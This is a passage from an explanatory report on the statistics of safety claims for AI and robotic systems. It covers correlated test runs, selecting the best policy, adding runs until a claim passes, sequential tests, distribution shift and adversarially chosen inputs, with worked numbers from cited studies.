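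The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator. Microsoft's report on Phi-4-Mini, for example, gives a 0% defect rate for self-harm. If that meant no failures, the upper bound on the true rate would be 14% after 20 runs and 0.3% after 1,000. The figure might also be a small positive rate rounded down. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral among 50 news posts.

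The audit is too narrow to show how common these practices are. It covers one claim per developer, and a document that omits the denominator from one claim may include it elsewhere. The search period ran to August 2026, but all seven selected documents date from January to August 2025, so they don't show how these developers report results for their newest models.

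## When the test runs do not represent later use

Every distribution-free bound described so far assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the conditions the system will later face. If they are not, a safety claim based on the bound can be false far more often than its confidence level implies.

### Runs that share a cause

Suppose the engineer recalibrates her robot arm every morning and makes five squeezes a day for 12 days, 60 in all. On 6% of mornings the calibration goes wrong, and every squeeze that day exceeds the bar. If the 60 squeezes were independent, an arm with a 6% failure rate would pass a 95/95 test only 2.4% of the time. But her arm passes whenever all 12 calibrations go well, which happens 48% of the time.

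Statisticians describe the loss as a smaller effective sample size. If the runs come in groups of m, and the results of two runs in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then n runs estimate a failure rate about as precisely as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. In the calibration example ρ is 1, so the 60 squeezes are worth 12. With ρ = 0.2 they would be worth about 33. Unfortunately the formula is least useful after a clean test, because 60 passes look the same whatever ρ is. An engineer who suspects a shared cause should therefore count groups instead of runs.

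The conclusion can depend on what is counted. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated graders of coding agents' patches (program changes) would reject patches they had previously accepted if their network access was cut off. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the change affected only tasks in the programming language Go, whose tests may download extra software. The researchers graded 59 previously accepted patches from 25 of these tasks three times each offline, and the grader rejected none.

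| What counts as one run | n | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each grading | 177 | 1.7% |
| Each patch | 59 | 4.95% |
| Each task | 25 | 11.29% |

The first bound comes from the formula for n clean runs. Ding and colleagues calculated the other two after the experiment and label them exploratory. They wanted to know whether the rejection rate could be as high as 3%. Grading one patch three times mostly shows that the grader is consistent, so the first row is weaker evidence against a 3% rate than it seems.

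The other two rows bound the share of patches that are rejected, at 4.95% if patches are independent, and the share of tasks with a rejected patch, at 11.29% if only tasks are independent. The second assumption is safer, because patches for the same task often need the same software. In another part of the study, with a different offline setup, six rejected patches came from only three tasks. The 11.29% bound also applies to the rejection rate for a patch picked at random from a new task, because that patch can be rejected only if its task has a rejected patch.

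Neither bound rules out a rejection rate of 3%. Ruling it out would take 99 independent patches without a rejection. If tasks are independent but patches for the same task are not, this benchmark is too small, because even no rejections on all 91 Go tasks available to the study would leave a bound of 3.24%.

The study also graded 222 patches in other languages, and the grader rejected none either. Adding them would lower the bound to 1.1%, but the offline setting changed nothing for these patches. They could not have failed for the reason under study, so they provide no evidence about the Go patches.

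Robots that perform many tasks raise the same problem. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeated trials of one task are dependent and give that task too much weight. They say an evaluator who wants to make a claim about a single trial of a new task should draw many tasks and run each one once.

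They offer a second method for a different claim, that the robot's average performance on a new task will meet a required level. The evaluator runs each sampled task many times and calculates a lower bound on the robot's average performance on that task. Each bound may be wrong with small probability β, and their theorem combines that risk with the risk of an unlucky sample of tasks. In one experiment they used 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each, β = 0.0001 and 99% overall confidence. At those settings, if all 200 lower bounds meet the required level, the theorem certifies that the robot's average performance will meet it on about 93% of new tasks.

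When the level is fixed in advance, a simpler argument gives a stronger result. Each task counts as one run, which passes if the task's lower bound meets the level. A bad task passes with probability at most β = 1/10,000, so if a share s of all tasks is good enough, a random task passes with probability at most s + (1 − s)β. If all 200 tasks pass, the usual bound for 200 clean runs certifies that at least 97.7% of tasks are good enough. The thousand trials per task make each pass or fail reliable, but the sample size is still n = 200.

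### Choosing the best and dropping the worst

Bounds also become unreliable when someone uses them to choose a policy. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical control policies, each tested on its own fresh runs. An engineer who picks the policy with the lowest bound gets the one with the luckiest runs. Because all 100 policies have the same true quantile, the lowest bound is valid only if all 100 bounds are. If each bound has exactly 95% confidence, that happens 0.6% of the time.

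This is the extreme case. If the policies differ so much that their costs never overlap, luck can't change the winner, and the confidence stays at 95%. The engineer doesn't know how different her policies are, so the correction has to allow for identical ones. To choose among m systems with an overall error level of δ, she calculates each bound with the stricter error level

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

This is the Šidák correction, which requires separate random draws for each system. If all the systems run on the same random test cases, Vincent and colleagues use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, δ/m.

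One test of the correction used a simulated robot hand that had to flip an egg of uncertain weight and friction. Each of 20 plans was run 30 times, and the plan with the lowest bound on its 0.7-quantile of cost was chosen, with an error level of δ = 0.2. Without the correction, the bound is the 24th of the 30 sorted costs. With it, the error level for each plan falls to 1.1%, and the bound is the 27th. The experiment was repeated 500 times. The uncorrected bound on the chosen plan was too low in more than 20% of the repetitions, and the corrected bound was too low in no more than 20%.

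The correction requires more runs, although the number grows slowly with the number of candidates. A 95/95 claim about the best of 20 systems takes at least 117 runs of each, and the best of 100 takes 148. Choosing the winner with a small test and then testing it again on fresh runs often takes fewer runs in total. With 20 runs of each of 20 systems, followed by 59 new runs of the winner, the total is 459 runs instead of 2,340. The second test needs no correction, because its results were not used to choose the winner. But it doesn't show how often the process that produced the winner fails, which matters if the developer will retrain the system regularly.

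Dropping runs is also a form of selection. It is harmless only if the reason for dropping a run is unrelated to the run's result, as when a power cut interrupts a trial at random.

Often nobody can tell whether the reason a run is missing is related to the result it would have given. Ding and colleagues evaluated 59 Go patches but had drawn 13 others that they couldn't evaluate. One reason was that their baseline, which replaced the network with stored copies of the software the tests needed, failed to reproduce the original acceptance. Some of these 13 patches might have been especially sensitive to missing downloads. If all 13 count as rejections, and patches are independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate rises from 4.95% to 27.17%. The true rate may well be far lower, but the higher bound doesn't depend on a guess about the missing results. The best way to reduce this uncertainty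 is to have fewer missing runs.

### Adding runs until the claim passes

Suppose the engineer plans a 95/95 test of 59 squeezes and one exceeds the bar. She can't accept the arm, but she knows that one failure is allowed in 93 runs, so she makes 34 more. If another squeeze fails, she continues to 124 runs, where two failures are allowed. She keeps every result, and each test on its own has an error level of 5%. But an arm that fails in just over 5% of runs now has several chances to pass:

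| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the bad arm has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

This is still better than starting again with 59 new runs after each failed test, which gives a 22% chance of false acceptance after five attempts. Stopping early to reject a system never increases the chance of false acceptance.

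An engineer who expects to need a second look can divide the error level between the two looks before she starts. Choi and colleagues recommend this because the chance that at least one of several verdicts is a false acceptance is no more than the sum of their error levels. With 2.5% for each look, she accepts the arm after 72 runs without a failure or, if there is a failure, after 110 runs with at most one in total. The chance of accepting the bad arm is then 3.8%, which is below 5% because the two looks share most of their runs and so their errors overlap.

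A publisher who may need more than one verdict has to divide the error level among them before the first. One of Choi and colleagues' examples is a recipe for training DeBERTa-v3-base that failed in 3 of 59 runs, slightly too often for a claim with a 10% error level. They suggest that more runs could settle the question. But the first verdict already used the whole 10%, so a second at the same level could bring the total error level to 20%. A publisher who did not plan for two verdicts from the beginning should report the higher total.

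Some tests let the engineer check the results any number of times. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2021) builds on these sequential tests, the best known of which is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. To apply Wald's test to the robot arm, the engineer starts with a score of 1. She multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each squeeze within the bar, and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each failure. She accepts the arm if the score ever reaches 20.

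If the arm fails in exactly 5% of runs, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If the arm fails more often, the score tends to shrink. Ville's inequality limits the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues. The chance of false acceptance therefore stays at or below 5% even if she checks after every squeeze. The 0.99 and 0.01 reflect her guess that the arm fails in about 1% of runs. If that guess is bad, the test takes longer, but the 5% limit still holds.

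The freedom to look at any time costs some extra runs:

| Failures so far | Runs needed, one planned test | Runs needed, two planned looks | Runs needed, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 110 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | – | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | – | 193 |

In the second column she has to choose one row before the test, while in the last column she can continue until the arm passes or her budget runs out.

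Wald's test gives a verdict about one bar. Howard and Ramdas provide upper and lower bounds on the quantile itself that are valid at every sample size at once. To bound the p-quantile from above after n runs, their simplest formula adds the margin

1.5 √(p(1 − p)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ, with ℓ = (1.4 ln ln(2.1n) + ln(5/δ))/n,

to the proportion, and takes the order statistic at that higher proportion. The engineer can stop for any reason, or go back and use the bound from an earlier sample size. They also prove that a margin which shrinks too fast is certain to fail at some point. The ordinary binomial rule has such a margin, so an engineer who recalculates its bound forever will eventually see it fall below the true quantile.

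For a tail quantile, this formula needs many runs before it gives any bound. A 95/95 claim needs at least 522 runs, compared with 59 for a single planned test. With 1,000 runs, the formula gives the 985th value as the bound, while the binomial rule gives the 962nd. Howard and Ramdas also have a version that must be solved numerically and is usually tighter in practice. For a single pass-or-fail claim, Wald's test needs far fewer runs.

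### Conditions that change after the test

None of these repairs helps if the system later operates under different conditions. The clearest example comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained BERT-base 59 times to detect made-up answers to questions. No run failed, and they could claim with 90% confidence that at most 3.8% of runs would. They then adapted this recipe and three others to detect made-up statements in dialogues and in summaries, with the same bar:

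| Model | Failed on questions | Failed on dialogues | Failed on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 59 | 20 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| BERT-large | 11 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46 of 59 | 21 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 of 59 | 28 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

The original claim about BERT-base was not mistaken, because training on dialogues counts as a new recipe. Making 5,900 runs on the question data instead of 59 would have given a tighter bound for that data, but the bound still would not have applied to training on dialogues.

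The new recipes trained for 75 steps instead of 120, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Also, the median cost of BERT-base on dialogues was 0.32, just above the bar of 0.30. Many of its failures were therefore near misses, and a slightly higher bar would have given a much lower failure count. The recipe still did much worse on dialogues than on questions, where its median cost was 0.03.

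Smaller changes have smaller effects. In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 old results from a self-improving coding agent in rebuilt versions of the same test environments, and 16 of the verdicts (0.83%) changed.

Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence survives a shift of limited size. They compare the share of simulated runs at or below each cost with the share of real runs at or below it, and call the largest shortfall in the real share α. If 96% of simulated squeezes but only 94% of real ones stay at or below 30 newtons, α is at least 0.02. In the worst case, a bound that was supposed to cover a proportion p of simulated runs has to cover p + α of them to be valid for real ones. Its confidence is therefore at least

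P(Bin(n, p + α) ≤ k − 1).

For a 95/95 claim, the guaranteed confidence falls quickly:

| Shift, α | Maximum of 59 runs | Third-largest of 124 runs | Runs needed to restore 95% confidence with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 91.0% | 87.7% | 74 |
| 0.02 | 83.4% | 72.2% | 99 |
| 0.03 | 69.6% | 45.2% | 149 |
| 0.04 | 44.7% | 12.8% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

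The confidence level for the third-largest of 124 falls faster because that value lies closer to the quantile and has less room for error. This gives some support to regulators who feel safer with the cruder 59-run test, but Vincent and colleagues advise against using a less precise bound as protection. They recommend deciding how large a shift to allow for and bounding the (p + α)-quantile instead, as in the last column, so that the safety margin is explicit.

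They checked both results in simulation by changing how much a robot's starting position varied. The confidence never fell below the predicted minimum. It was often much higher, because the formula allows for the most harmful shift of a given size, while some of the changes made the task easier. Bounds with a built-in allowance kept their stated confidence as long as the real shift was no larger than the allowance.

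Choosing α is difficult because measuring it takes many real runs. Showing with the DKW inequality that the shift is at most 0.02 at every point in the distribution would take at least 3,745 real runs, even if the simulator's distribution were known exactly, whereas 59 clean real runs would support the 95/95 claim without a simulator. In practice, α is therefore usually a judgment, and the stated confidence depends on it. An allowance also cannot cover a large change. When BERT-base moved from questions to dialogues, the share of runs that met the bar fell from 100% to 31%, a shift of about 0.69.

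When conditions change a lot, the only dependable fix is to make new runs under the new conditions. A few are often enough to show that an old claim no longer applies. If the 3.8% bound still held for BERT-base on dialogues, two or more failures in five runs would occur at most 1.3% of the time. At the failure rate Choi and colleagues observed, they would occur about 97% of the time. Two failures in five runs would therefore be a strong reason to abandon the old claim, though five runs without a failure would not confirm it.

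### Inputs that an opponent chooses

Results from random test runs apply when later inputs also arrive at random. An adversary instead looks for inputs that make the system fail. If one input in a million causes a failure, it will come up about once in a million random runs, but an adversary who has found it can use it every time.

The maximum across runs and the quantile bound both fail against an adversary because they limit only the share of random inputs that lead to serious harm. This share has no fixed relation to the harm an adversary can cause. Even after a million random runs without harm, up to about three inputs per million could still be harmful. More runs reduce that number, but an adversary may need only one such input. An allowance for distribution shift doesn't help either, because the adversary's inputs may all come from the part of the distribution that the claim leaves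 out.

An evaluator can test against adversaries by counting each attack as one run. If the attackers are a random sample of some population and work independently, the usual bounds hold for attackers from that population with the same time and tools. Real adversaries learn from earlier attempts and share what works, so later attacks may depend on earlier ones and differ from those in the test. A claim that no adversary can ever succeed is a strict worst-case claim, so it needs an argument based on how the system works.
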